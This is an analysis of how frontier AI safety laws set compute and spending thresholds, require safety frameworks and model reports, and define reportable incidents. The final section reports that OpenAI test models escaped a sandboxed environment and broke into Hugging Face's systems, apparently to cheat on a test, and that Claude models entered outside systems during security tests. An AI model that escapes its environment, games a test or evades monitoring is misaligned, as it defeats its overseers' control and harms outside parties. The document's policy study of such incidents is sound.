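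Coverage under the EU AI Act depends only on the model. Basic duties on documentation and copyright begin at 10^23 training operations, and the duties for systemic risk begin at 10^25. The law presumes that a model above 10^25 poses systemic risk, but its developer may try to show that it is an exception. The European AI Office, part of the Commission, can also designate a model below 10^25 as posing systemic risk.

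### Estimating training compute

In symbols, the usual estimate of training compute is

C = 6 × N × D,

where N stands for the weights (also called parameters) and D for the training tokens. The six comes from counting operations. To process one token, the network multiplies a number by each weight and adds up the results, which takes two operations per weight. Working out how to adjust the weights afterwards takes about four more.

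Two invented companies show how the tests work. Developer A has $20 billion of annual revenue and a model with 10^12 weights, trained on 5 × 10^13 tokens. Developer B has $200 million of revenue and a model with 2 × 10^11 weights, trained on 1.5 × 10^13 tokens.

Developer A: 6 × 10^12 × (5 × 10^13) = 3 × 10^26 operations

Developer B: 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25 operations

Coverage under some of the laws also depends on spending. Suppose A has spent $6 billion a year on frontier research and development for the past three years, and B $150 million a year. SB 1047 also covered only models whose training compute cost more than $100 million. A rented chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second for $2 an hour delivers about 7 × 10^17 operations per dollar. At that price, A's training run costs about $420 million and B's about $25 million.

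| Law | Test for the model | Test for the company | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | Above 10^25, or designated | None | Covered | Covered |
| SB 53 | Above 10^26 | Over $500 million revenue for the heavier duties | Heavier duties | Not covered |
| RAISE Act | Above 10^26, with a link to New York | Over $500 million revenue for the heavier duties | Heavier duties | Not covered |
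| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Above 10^26 and over $100 million in compute | None | Covered | Not covered |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Above 10^26 | Two tiers of revenue and spending over 36 months | Very large tier | Not covered |
| AB 1 (bill) | Above 10^25 | Over $100 million a year on frontier research for the heavier duties | Heavier duties | Heavier duties |
| SB 27 (bill) | Above 10^25 | Over $1 billion a year on frontier research | Covered | Not covered |

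Every law in the table covers A, so the drafter's decision is about companies like B, which today has full duties in Europe and none in California. AB 1 would move B directly from no duties to the heaviest ones. If B cut its research spending to $90 million, it would have only the duties that AB 1 places on all frontier developers.

B could also come under SB 53 with its next model. If that model had three times the weights and twice the training tokens, training it would take 1.08 × 10^26 operations and make B a frontier developer. If B's revenue were still $200 million, it would have to produce the short model report and incident reports but not a safety framework, even though its model would be in the same class as A's.

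For models that use only some of their weights for each token, a design known as a mixture of experts, N in the formula should be the number of weights used per token. If A's model used a tenth of its weights at a time, its training compute would be 3 × 10^25 operations, and neither SB 53 nor the FRONTIER Act would cover A at all. The Chinese company DeepSeek's V3 model, for example, has 671 billion weights, uses 37 billion of them per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Counting all the weights gives 6 × 10^25 operations, but counting only those used per token gives 3.3 × 10^24, which is below even the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

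### How many models pass each line

Few models exceed the higher threshold, according to public estimates. In May 2026, the research group Epoch AI, whose figures CSIS uses, listed three models above 10^26 operations: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. It listed about fifteen more between 10^25 and 10^26. Lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would therefore cover about six times as many models. Carnegie Endowment (2025) also reported in October 2025 that only a few models exceeded SB 53's threshold.

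These counts are probably too low. Developers seldom publish the numbers that go into the formula, so outsiders have to estimate them from indirect evidence such as the size of a data centre. All three models that Epoch lists above 10^26 operations date from 2025, although developers had released many stronger models by May 2026. CSIS infers that SB 53 would in practice cover only xAI and OpenAI. That would leave out Anthropic and Google, whose models compete directly with OpenAI's. Missing data seems a likelier reason for their absence than small training runs.

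A regulator that relied on public estimates would have the same difficulty, because it could not tell whether a company that filed nothing was below the threshold or breaking the law. Requiring developers to report training compute to the regulator in confidence, starting somewhat below the threshold, would settle most such cases with little added burden.

### Where training compute misleads

Training compute is the amount of computation used to train a model. Developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount, and some of these methods barely change the total counted under the law.

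One is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. The small model acquires some of the large one's abilities, but its total does not include the operations used to train the large one. If B trained a model with 3 × 10^10 weights on 5 × 10^12 tokens generated by A's model, the formula would give 9 × 10^23 operations, far below every line in the table. An earlier version of the RAISE Act covered distilled models whose compute cost at least $5 million. CSIS links that clause to alarm over DeepSeek's cheap R1 model, released in January 2025, and suggests that legislators dropped the clause because other techniques could also produce small, powerful models.

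The legal total includes reinforcement learning, but a developer that puts only its pre-training tokens into the formula will miss it. Suppose pre-training takes 8 × 10^25 operations and reinforcement learning takes 3 × 10^25. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the model crosses the 10^26 threshold near the end of its training. Because SB 53 also counts computing that a developer intends to use, it applies from the start to a company that planned both stages, but only partway through to one that decides on the extra training later. The count is also less certain for reinforcement learning, because the model generates many trial answers that the developer then discards. A careful statute would specify whether the operations that produced those answers count.

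None of the laws in the table counts the computing that a model uses after training. Many current models work through a problem at length before answering, and they do better on hard problems when they have more time. Writing one token takes about two operations per weight, so B's model needs about 4 × 10^11 operations per token. Writing a hundred times as many tokens takes a hundred times as much computing but adds nothing to the model's training total. A customer with a large budget could get more dangerous help from the same model than the developer saw in its tests. A compute threshold cannot capture this, so testing has to account for it.

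Better algorithms gradually reduce the computing needed for any given ability. If that amount halved every year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 1.25 × 10^25 in three years and fall below AB 1's threshold in the fourth. Lifland and colleagues base their main criticism of SB 27 on this process. Meanwhile, chips become cheaper and budgets grow, so more companies train models above any fixed threshold, including companies well behind the leaders. The threshold can therefore become too broad and too narrow at the same time, and no single change to the number would fix both problems.

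SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act cover only models trained on broad data and designed for general use. A model built solely to design proteins would fall outside both, however much compute was used to train it, even though Newsom warned when he vetoed SB 1047 that small, specialised models might be dangerous. Covering specialised models would require a separate definition, probably based on the training data or on what the model can do.

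Training compute remains the best first filter, because a developer can estimate it before training begins and a regulator can check it against records of chip use. But using less compute than the legal threshold is poor evidence that a model is safe.

### Regulating the model or the company

These weaknesses have led some drafters to look at the company instead of the model. Much of what a frontier law tries to influence is company practice, such as how the company guards its weights, who can overrule the safety staff, and what it lets its models do during research. A model's abilities also depend on more than its own training run. According to CSIS, the final run for DeepSeek-R1 reportedly cost about $6 million, but hundreds of experiments came before it and the total seems to have been much higher. Michigan's pending H.B. 4668 tries to account for this by covering developers that spend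 over $5 million on compute for a model and over $100 million on all their models in twelve months.

A proposed ballot initiative, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, goes furthest towards a company test. It would cover companies that meet any two of several measures of scale. For example, a company would qualify, without a count of computing operations, if it was valued at more than $10 billion, with much of that value based on AI, and had raised more than $1 billion for AI development.

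Tests based on company size can miss a small firm that distils or steals a powerful model, because it may have almost no revenue or research budget. They can also cover a retailer that has huge sales but trains only modest models. In the California Report, Bommasani and colleagues similarly advised against relying on generic measures of a developer's size.

Spending is a better measure than revenue because it tracks what a company is trying to build, but the drafter must define it. The FRONTIER Act defines it broadly, counting money spent on AI development, training, modification, security and evaluation, whether the company's accounts treat it as a running cost or an investment. SB 27's definition is narrower. Lifland and colleagues point out that only research spending on models above 10^25 operations counts towards its $1 billion threshold, so a company could easily leave the bill's scope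 by shifting its research to smaller models.

Most of the laws in the table use compute to decide which companies are covered and money to decide how much they must do. This division makes sense for cost, since a compliance staff costing $20 million a year would take 13 per cent of B's research budget but only a third of 1 per cent of A's. It makes less sense for danger, because the harm a model could do does not depend on its developer's sales. A drafter who wants to spare small firms can reduce their paperwork and still require them to test for the worst risks. AB 1 does this by applying its duty to assess models to all frontier developers.

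When a law imposes duties only on companies that meet two tests, as SB 53 does with its heavier duties, a developer can avoid those duties by staying below either threshold. Letting the regulator designate a developer that fails one test but has a demonstrably dangerous model would close this gap, but companies near the thresholds would be less certain whether the duties apply to them.

### Modified, open-weight and foreign models

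Many companies build on models that others have trained, so the law must specify when a modified model becomes the modifier's responsibility. Suppose company A publishes its model's weights, and company B downloads them and fine-tunes the model with another 10^24 operations. Training the modified model took more than 3 × 10^26 operations in total, but B performed less than 1 per cent of them.

SB 53 probably leaves B out, because its definition of a frontier developer refers to computing that "the person has used, or intends to use", and B used little. The FRONTIER Act lacks those words and defines a frontier developer as an entity that has trained a frontier model. It also counts the original training run towards the model's total computing. Read literally, the Act might make B a frontier developer because of its small modification, which is very unlikely to be what the sponsors want. A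 short clause limiting the count to the company's own computing would remove the doubt.

SB 1047 set a separate threshold for modified models. Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* gives it as 3 × 10^25 operations of fine-tuning, while CSIS gives 10^25, with a compute cost of at least $10 million. Below the threshold, the modified model counted as a derivative and the original developer remained responsible for it, so A would have been responsible for B's version. Developers who publish their models' weights objected to this sort of rule because they cannot control what others do with the weights. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat the modifier as the provider of a new model once the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. For A's model, that threshold is 10^26 operations, a hundred times what B used.

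All of these thresholds can miss the most dangerous modifications, which are often among the smallest because removing a model's safeguards takes very little computing. It is better to act before the weights become public, while the original developer can still test how easily someone else could remove the safeguards.

None of the laws exempts large open-weight models from its main safety duties. The EU AI Act excuses openly licensed models from some documentation, but not if they pose systemic risk. SB 53 counts publishing weights as deployment, so a new frontier model needs a report when its weights are published. It is less clear whether a developer needs a new report when it publishes the weights of a model it already sells through an app, because the model itself has not changed. The FRONTIER Act covers this case by listing the release of weights among the changes that can count as a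 "substantial modification" and so require a new assessment of catastrophic risk.

Foreign developers face the same numerical tests as American ones, though a state may have difficulty enforcing its law abroad. The exception is the ballot initiative, which applies only to companies with their main frontier research site or at least 100 frontier AI staff in California. A greater problem is that efficient foreign models may fall below the thresholds. The Carnegie Endowment noted that DeepSeek's models fell below SB 53's threshold even though their safeguards were weaker than those of the leading American developers. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would not have covered DeepSeek's V3. CSIS suggests that Michigan could let an official designate models like R1 and drop its low cost threshold, which would also cover many harmless models.

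### Changing the thresholds

Any fixed threshold will go out of date, so the drafter has to decide who may change it. Bommasani and colleagues argued that lawmakers should be able to replace the measure as well as adjust the figure. In the EU, the Commission can amend the threshold without new legislation, and the AI Office can respond even faster by designating individual models. Gluck notes that New York gives its regulator direct power to make rules.

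Under the FRONTIER Act, the under secretary of commerce would review the thresholds at least every two years but could only raise them. A change would take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication. The bill requires the under secretary to set each threshold so that it covers the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, and to consider advances in algorithms, among other factors. Yet those advances are the main reason to lower a compute threshold, which only Congress could do. The ban on lowering thresholds protects small companies from an official who wants to widen the law's reach. It also means that if the regulator found dangerous abilities in models trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, it could not extend the law to cover them.

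California keeps the decision with the legislature. An earlier version of SB 53 let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but amendments removed that power. A draft clause that CSIS quotes would still have required the Attorney General to return to the legislature before adding less well-resourced developers. In the act's findings, as reproduced by AGORA, the legislature acknowledges that smaller developers, or those behind the frontier, may come to pose catastrophic risks and that this may require further legislation.

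The state's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions every year. According to the law firm Goodwin (2025), the department has to consider thresholds in federal law and international standards, the views of industry, academics and the open-source community, how easily a company can tell whether it is covered, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. These criteria favour simple numerical thresholds. A test based on what a model can do would fit the law's purpose better, but a developer could not apply it before training, and outsiders could not check it without access to the model.

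The department's first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an official list of reports that agencies owe the legislature. If the department meets the deadline, legislators will have its advice when they begin work on AB 1's lower compute threshold and new spending test.

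## Writing the duty to disclose safety plans and new models

A frontier AI law can require a developer to produce a standing safety framework, a report on each new or substantially changed model, and periodic reports on the risks of using models inside the company. Outsiders need the framework to know what the developer has promised, and the model reports to judge whether the developer kept those promises. The internal-use reports cover models that outsiders cannot examine.

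### The safety framework

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to review its published framework at least once a year. Under the text in Public.law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, the developer must describe how it approaches ten topics:

- using national and international standards and industry best practice
- setting the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and testing for them
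- applying safeguards when the tests show such a risk
- reviewing the tests and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company
- using third parties to assess risks and safeguards
- updating the framework, and deciding which changes to a model are large enough to require a new report
- securing the weights of unreleased models
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
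- governing the company so that staff carry out these processes
- managing the risks of internal use, including a model that gets around oversight

The list is long, but a developer only has to "describe" its "approach" to each item. Developer A, the larger of the two invented companies, could probably satisfy the clause on third parties by writing that it hires them when it thinks they would help.

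The FRONTIER Act would narrow that freedom by giving the under secretary of commerce 180 days to write minimum requirements for frameworks. According to Mowshowitz, AB 1 treats recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk, so frameworks would also have to cover it.

### The model report

SB 53 requires every frontier developer to produce a report that gives the company's website, a way to contact the company, and the model's release date, supported languages, output types, intended uses and any restrictions on use. Only large frontier developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the involvement of outside evaluators and the other steps they took under their frameworks.

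If Developer B's next model made it a frontier developer but not a large one, its report could fit on one page and leave out that the model had done well on a test of bioweapons knowledge. The FRONTIER Act would prevent this omission by requiring every frontier developer's report to cover the model's capabilities and risk assessments.

The EU spreads the same disclosures across several documents. Article 53 of the AI Act applies even to general-purpose models far below the frontier. It requires technical documentation, which, according to *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026), covers a model's architecture, training process and data governance. The developer must keep this documentation ready for the authorities and give a shorter version to companies that build on the model. It must also publish a summary of its training data, mainly so that copyright holders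 can tell whether it used their work.

SB 53 does not require developers to disclose information about their training data. A separate California statute, AB 2013, requires this of generative AI developers. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) describes enforcement of both the European and Californian data rules as weak.

Developers can sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. For models with systemic risk, the code adds a safety framework and a model report, which signatories send to the AI Office. The model report must explain why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable and under what conditions that reasoning would fail. SB 53 requires results but not the reasoning, so a reader may learn that a model scored 40 per cent on a test of dangerous capabilities but not why the company thought that score was low enough.

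New York also requires large developers to disclose information about the company itself. *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*, a comparison by the Future of Privacy Forum, explains that a large developer may not operate a frontier model in the state until it has filed a statement of its ownership, addresses and contact points, which it must renew at least every two years. The state's Department of Financial Services may also consider new reporting or publication duties, so New York could require more detail without a new statute.

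### Reports on internal use

Under SB 53, large developers send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. They send it every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Legislators had planned to make these assessments public, but late amendments made them confidential, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. The summaries are also exempt from the state's public-records law.

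The clause has two weaknesses. A developer that makes no assessment during a quarter has nothing to summarise. Three months is also a long wait for a summary when a model writes much of a company's code. If A starts using a new model in early January and files its summary in early April, the model may have helped design its successor before any official hears of it.

AB 1 would require an assessment before internal use of a model begins. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to report catastrophic risk from their models, including risk from internal use, to the under secretary.

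After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI asked California to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation, although it had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier. The company then announced that its unreleased model Astra had reached a critical threshold for cyberattacks and that it had paused some internal work (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). SB 53 did not require OpenAI to disclose any of this publicly before the model's release.

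| Law | Safety framework | Model report | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Public; ten topics | Public; risk summaries from large developers only | Confidential summaries, every three months by default |
| RAISE Act | Close to SB 53 | Close to SB 53; separate ownership statement | Framework must address it |
| EU Code of Practice | Sent to the AI Office | Sent to the AI Office, with reasons for accepting the risk | No separate periodic report |
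| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Public; federal minimum contents | Public; risk assessments from all frontier developers | Large developers report catastrophic risks |
| AB 1 (bill) | Adds self-improvement to the risks | Builds on SB 53 | Risk assessment before use begins |

### Public and confidential versions

Developers have two good reasons to keep some information from the public. The first is security. Suppose A's testers find a way of phrasing requests that gets past the model's safeguards 3 times in 100. Publishing the phrasing would help attackers, but they would learn little from the success rate that they could not find out by trying.

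The other reason for withholding information is to protect trade secrets. A rival could learn a lot from a full account of how a developer trained its model, but frontier AI laws require little of that detail. The threshold for delaying a release, or the name of the official who can order the delay, has hardly any value to a competitor. A bad test result is not a trade secret just because disclosing it might embarrass the company or reduce its sales.

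Publication lets people outside government check a company's claims, which matters when the responsible agency has few staff, because a confidential filing is useful only if an official reads it. But developers will write more candidly for a regulator than for journalists and litigants, and a confidential filing is less open to the objection that the law compels speech.

These are arguments for two versions of each document, a complete one for the regulator and a redacted one for the public. SB 53 provides only for the redacted one. A developer may redact what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original for five years. But the act does not require it to send the original to anyone, so officials will normally see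 only the redacted version.

The FRONTIER Act would require very large developers to hire private verifiers, who could see unredacted material at any time, according to the Office of Representative Lori Trahan. Large developers would also have to publish a redacted version of their yearly audit report. Unlike California's law, the bill allows redactions to protect "risk-prevention mechanisms". A developer could take this as permission to redact its description of the safeguards, the part the public most needs to see.

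A drafter could improve on both texts with a short clause requiring the developer to file the complete version with the regulator on the day it publishes the redacted one. The clause would also let the regulator order the developer to restore a passage after hearing the developer's objections. It could also bar developers from redacting test results and release decisions as trade secrets, leaving security as the only ground for withholding them.

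The main objection to filing everything is that one government office would hold every leading developer's secrets and become a target for spies. Officials could instead inspect the most sensitive material, such as how a company guards its weights, on the company's premises. Partial publication is also workable, since Anthropic issued a redacted risk report in August 2026 (cited in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026).

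### When the report is due

Publishing the model report on the day of release, as SB 53 allows, protects the company's launch plans and does not delay the release. But outside experts then first read about the model's risks when millions of people can already use it. If they find a mistake, the company has to withdraw the model instead of postponing its release.

A confidential filing two weeks before release would give the regulator time to ask questions without revealing the launch to competitors. It need not delay the model much, because the developer has to finish its tests before release anyway. The benefit depends on what the regulator can do with the answers, because without a power to intervene it would only learn of a problem earlier.

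The drafter also has to define which updates need a new report. Developers now update models so often that a poor definition could make the duty meaningless. SB 53 leaves the definition to each developer, which explains its test in its framework. The FRONTIER Act would have the under secretary set criteria by rule.

Suppose A counts a model as substantially modified when its score on a set of hacking exercises rises by 10 points from one version to the next. Three updates of 6 points each would raise the score by 18 points without triggering a report. If A had to compare each version with the last one it reported, the second update would bring the rise to 12 points and A would have to file a report.

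### Vague and checkable commitments

The first thorough scoring of developers' frameworks appeared just before SB 53 took effect. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent, with Anthropic highest at 34 per cent and Cohere lowest at 8 per cent.

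Low marks against the standards of nuclear power are unsurprising in an industry this young. The more useful figure is 54 per cent, the score a hypothetical company would get by adopting the best practice among the twelve on each criterion. Each of those practices already existed in some company's framework, so it is hard to argue that such commitments are impractical. However, the scores measure only what companies have written down, and a company may do more or less in practice.

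Stelling and colleagues also describe the wording that makes frameworks hard to enforce. Most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps like pausing development. All twelve scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Several measure their models' risk relative to that of competitors' models, so if one company weakens its safeguards, the others can follow without breaking a promise.

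Wording can also become vaguer over time. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) found that Google DeepMind's framework once set a threshold for models that substantially speed up AI research ("e.g. 2x") compared with 2020 to 2024 rates. A later version removed the number and the dates and referred only to "historical rates", though the company's announcement described the new thresholds as "sharpened".

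Developer A might write a clause like this about hacking:

> If a frontier model shows severe cyber capabilities, we may consider delaying its release and will apply additional safeguards as appropriate.

A court could hardly find that A had broken this promise, whatever it did. A checkable version would be longer:

> Before releasing any frontier model, we will run the 20 network-intrusion exercises described in Appendix A. If the model completes five or more without human help, we will not release it until an outside team has spent at least 200 hours trying to get past its safeguards and has succeeded with fewer than 1 in 100 harmful requests. We will publish both results, and the head of safety will sign the decision.

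An auditor could check the second clause against A's records in an afternoon. The clause could still be too lax, because nothing in it shows that five exercises is the right number. The law can require precision without deciding what the right number is. It could oblige the developer to name, for each category of catastrophic risk, the test it will run, the result that triggers action, the action it will then take and the official who decides.

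The case against so much detail is that tests go out of date quickly. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that mandated transparency suits a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. Ziosi lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California still has to make. But a number in a company's own framework is much easier to replace than one in a statute. Another problem is that a developer can train its model to pass a published test. A could avoid this by giving the exercises to the regulator in confidence and publishing only a description.

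Some critics think better drafting of these documents would not solve the main problem. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* rated SB 53 no higher than "partial" on any of ten principles and concluded that the act "merely provides disclosure of intentions". Several of the low marks are for things the act never attempted, such as banning the release of dangerous models. The criticism about intentions is fair for frameworks, which describe what a company plans to do, but less fair for model reports, which must include the company's test results.

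### Holding a developer to its own plan

The first public dispute about SB 53's duty to follow a published framework came within six weeks of the act taking effect. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, complained about OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the model was the company's first to reach the "high" level of cybersecurity risk in its framework. At that level, the framework provides for safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself, such as deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

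OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law. It reads the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only when a model combines high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. Based on indirect tests and its own experts' judgement, it said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy. OpenAI accepted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had tried to clarify it in the model's safety report. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

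Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that now co-sponsors AB 1, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

Even if OpenAI's reading is correct, the episode shows a weakness in the duty. The company explained an unclear promise in the same document that announced the release, so nobody outside could have known beforehand which safeguards the promise required. OpenAI's reading also depended on a quality that only its own staff had assessed, using tests they regarded as stand-ins for a proper measurement.

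The law could state that the framework published before a release governs that release, and that an explanation in a model report does not amend it. If a clause has two reasonable readings, the stricter one could apply unless the developer had published a clarification in advance. Courts similarly read an unclear contract term against the party that wrote it. The model report could also list every threshold in the framework and record whether the model reached it and which safeguards the company then applied. Such a list would have narrowed the dispute between the Midas Project and OpenAI to a single entry.

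If the law binds developers this tightly, it should make plans easy to amend but require a company to publish each amendment before relying on it. A plan from January may be out of date by June, and a company that has found a better safeguard should not break the law by using it. SB 53 instead gives companies 30 days to publish a material change. A company that raised a threshold on 1 March and released a model on 5 March could wait until 30 March to publish the new framework. The act does not specify which version binds the company in the meantime.

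### Revisions since SB 53 took effect

Developers kept revising their frameworks after the act took effect. Zhu collected 43 versions of twelve companies' frameworks, including 2026 versions from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI's latest version in the collection is from before the act took effect.

Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve pairs of successive versions to measure how openly companies revise their promises. For each material change, Zhu checked whether the company's own account of the revision would tell a reader that the commitment had changed, and in which direction. For 64 per cent of the changes, it would not. In about half of those cases, the account mentioned the general type of commitment, but companies did not mention 30 per cent of all changes in any form.

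The lower figure is safer to rely on. Zhu used Claude models to help code the changes, and no second person coded them independently. The models' answers often differed on whether a company had announced a change fully or only in part, but were much more consistent on whether it had mentioned the change at all.

Among changes to existing commitments, 75 per cent weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Zhu also counted 173 new commitments. With those included, 249 changes added or strengthened a commitment and 230 weakened, removed or moved one. Neither count shows whether the frameworks became safer overall, because each treats a minor new procedure and the loss of an important threshold as equal. Companies were less open about the weakenings, failing to identify 70 per cent of them, compared with 52 per cent of the changes that strengthened a commitment.

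SB 53 requires developers to justify each material modification, but Zhu found no improvement after the act took effect. The share of unidentified changes was 60 per cent in the three earlier revisions and 67 per cent in the five later ones. Eight revisions are too few to show what the act caused. xAI published no account of any of its revisions, including one in June 2026 with 44 material changes. Zhu does not call this a breach, and the act does not define "material modification".

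The most likely reason for the lack of improvement is that a company can give a good justification for changing its framework without listing what changed. The EU's Code calls for a changelog covering both how and why the framework changed, and for the new text to reach the AI Office within five business days, but a general description of the changes would satisfy the changelog requirement. Zhu proposes that developers be required to list each changed commitment and the direction of the change. A marked-up copy of the text would provide much of this information with very little effort. Anthropic publishes one for most revisions of its main framework, but did not for the largest, in which Zhu counted 86 material changes.

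The law should also specify which of a developer's documents are binding. Anthropic has a compliance framework separate from its main safety policy, and Zhu found that it had moved its commitments on security audits from the policy to the framework without explaining the connection. Anthropic had also withdrawn the framework's three earlier versions, so outsiders cannot check its list of changes against the texts. Requiring developers to name their binding documents and keep every past version online would prevent both problems.

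### False and misleading statements

SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. Neither rule applies to statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

Legislators added this exemption late, and there is a good argument for it. Testing is inexact, and a company that risked a penalty for every honest error would disclose as little as possible. The exemption covers only statements that are both honest and reasonable, so it does not protect a developer that sincerely believes a claim it never checked. If developer A announced that it had run every test in its framework when its staff had skipped one, it could not rely on good faith alone.

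The act does not specify who must prove that a statement was reasonable. It makes sense to put the burden on the developer, which holds the test records and internal messages. Otherwise, the Attorney General would have to show what the company knew before the state had seen most of the evidence.

The act also doesn't require developers to correct published statements that turn out to be wrong. Suppose developer A reports in March that its model cannot plan a network attack, and in May a customer with better software gets the model to do so. The March statement was reasonable at the time, and the act lets A leave it online. The EU's Code requires developers to update a model report when they have reason to believe that its justification no longer holds. An American statute could similarly require the developer to publish a correction within 30 days of the discovery.

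## Writing the duty to report incidents and protecting staff who speak up

Incident reports cover the occasions when a model did not behave as the developer's safety framework and model reports said it expected. A clause requiring incident reports must specify which events count, when the reporting period starts, how long it lasts, who receives the report and what the public is told. The definition of an incident matters most, because a developer does not have to report anything outside it, however short the deadline.

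### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing escaped an environment meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems Hugging Face uses to serve its customers, apparently to cheat on the test, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Other accounts mention hundreds of agents, which is consistent with there being two models because many agents can run on one model.

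The news came from the companies involved, not from a regulator. *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026), a commentary from the Canary Institute, reports that Hugging Face disclosed the break-in first and OpenAI gave its own account five days later. Brando Benifei, a lead negotiator of the AI Act in the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese news service Yicai.

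Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar accidents within days. OpenAI's agents had also been breaking out for months before the attack on Hugging Face. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic described four cases in which Claude models had entered real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged their behaviour reckless but found no attempt at concealment.

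### Which events count

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident, listed in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025):

- someone accesses, alters or copies a frontier model's weights without permission, and death or bodily injury results
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

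No account of the July incident mentions an injury, so the clauses on weights and loss of control, which require one, don't apply. The incident was a cyberattack by models that had escaped their developer, and under the act both cyberattacks and such escapes are ways a catastrophe can occur. But nobody has estimated the damage at anywhere near the required billion dollars.

Only the deception clause is left. A lawyer for the state could argue that models that evade their monitors have deceived the developer, and that OpenAI had not designed the test to provoke deception. The lawyer could add that models able to break into a company unaided have shown a higher risk of a catastrophic attack. OpenAI could answer that bypassing a technical barrier does not deceive anyone, and that one intrusion with limited damage is weak evidence of a risk of mass casualties. The act does not define "deceptive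 techniques", and it applies only to models above its compute threshold.

California said the incident did not meet the reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, but the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan calls it "unclear" whether any incident of the past year did. A court may rule on the question if the Attorney General's November lawsuit against OpenAI relies on SB 53.

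The narrow wording was deliberate. Amendments in September 2025 limited some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm", according to the California Legislature's analysis for the final votes, *Senate Third Reading SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to report within 72 hours any incident that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, including one in which a model acted without a user's request. Pho writes that Senator Wiener thinks Newsom should have accepted SB 1047.

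New York's RAISE Act uses essentially the same four categories as SB 53, so it leaves the same doubt. In the EU, a serious incident is one that leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations. The Code of Practice also sets a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks. The break-in at Hugging Face fits that description, although whether it was "serious" is open to argument. Benifei's complaint does not prove that OpenAI failed to report it, because a member of parliament might not see a confidential filing.

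The FRONTIER Act copies California's list but removes the words about death and injury from the clauses on weights and loss of control. *Congress moves at tech pace* takes this to mean that developers must report any model that breaks out of its test environment, and recommends defining "loss of control" to make this clear. Anthropic's cases show why a definition is needed, since a company could argue that it never lost control of a model that was carrying out its assigned task, and that the network settings were at fault. The law could prevent this by covering any model that acts outside the boundary its developer set, even if the developer's own mistake allowed it.

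AB 1 would expand the definition of a reportable incident to include the summer's loss-of-control incidents. OpenAI has proposed narrower wording, quoted by Constantin, that would extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, but only for conduct that could get past another company's security and compromise its confidential information. That would cover the Hugging Face incident but not a model that escaped its test environment and disabled the developer's own monitoring, which is at least as worrying.

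| Law | Deadline | Who receives the report | Does the July incident count? |
|---|---|---|---|
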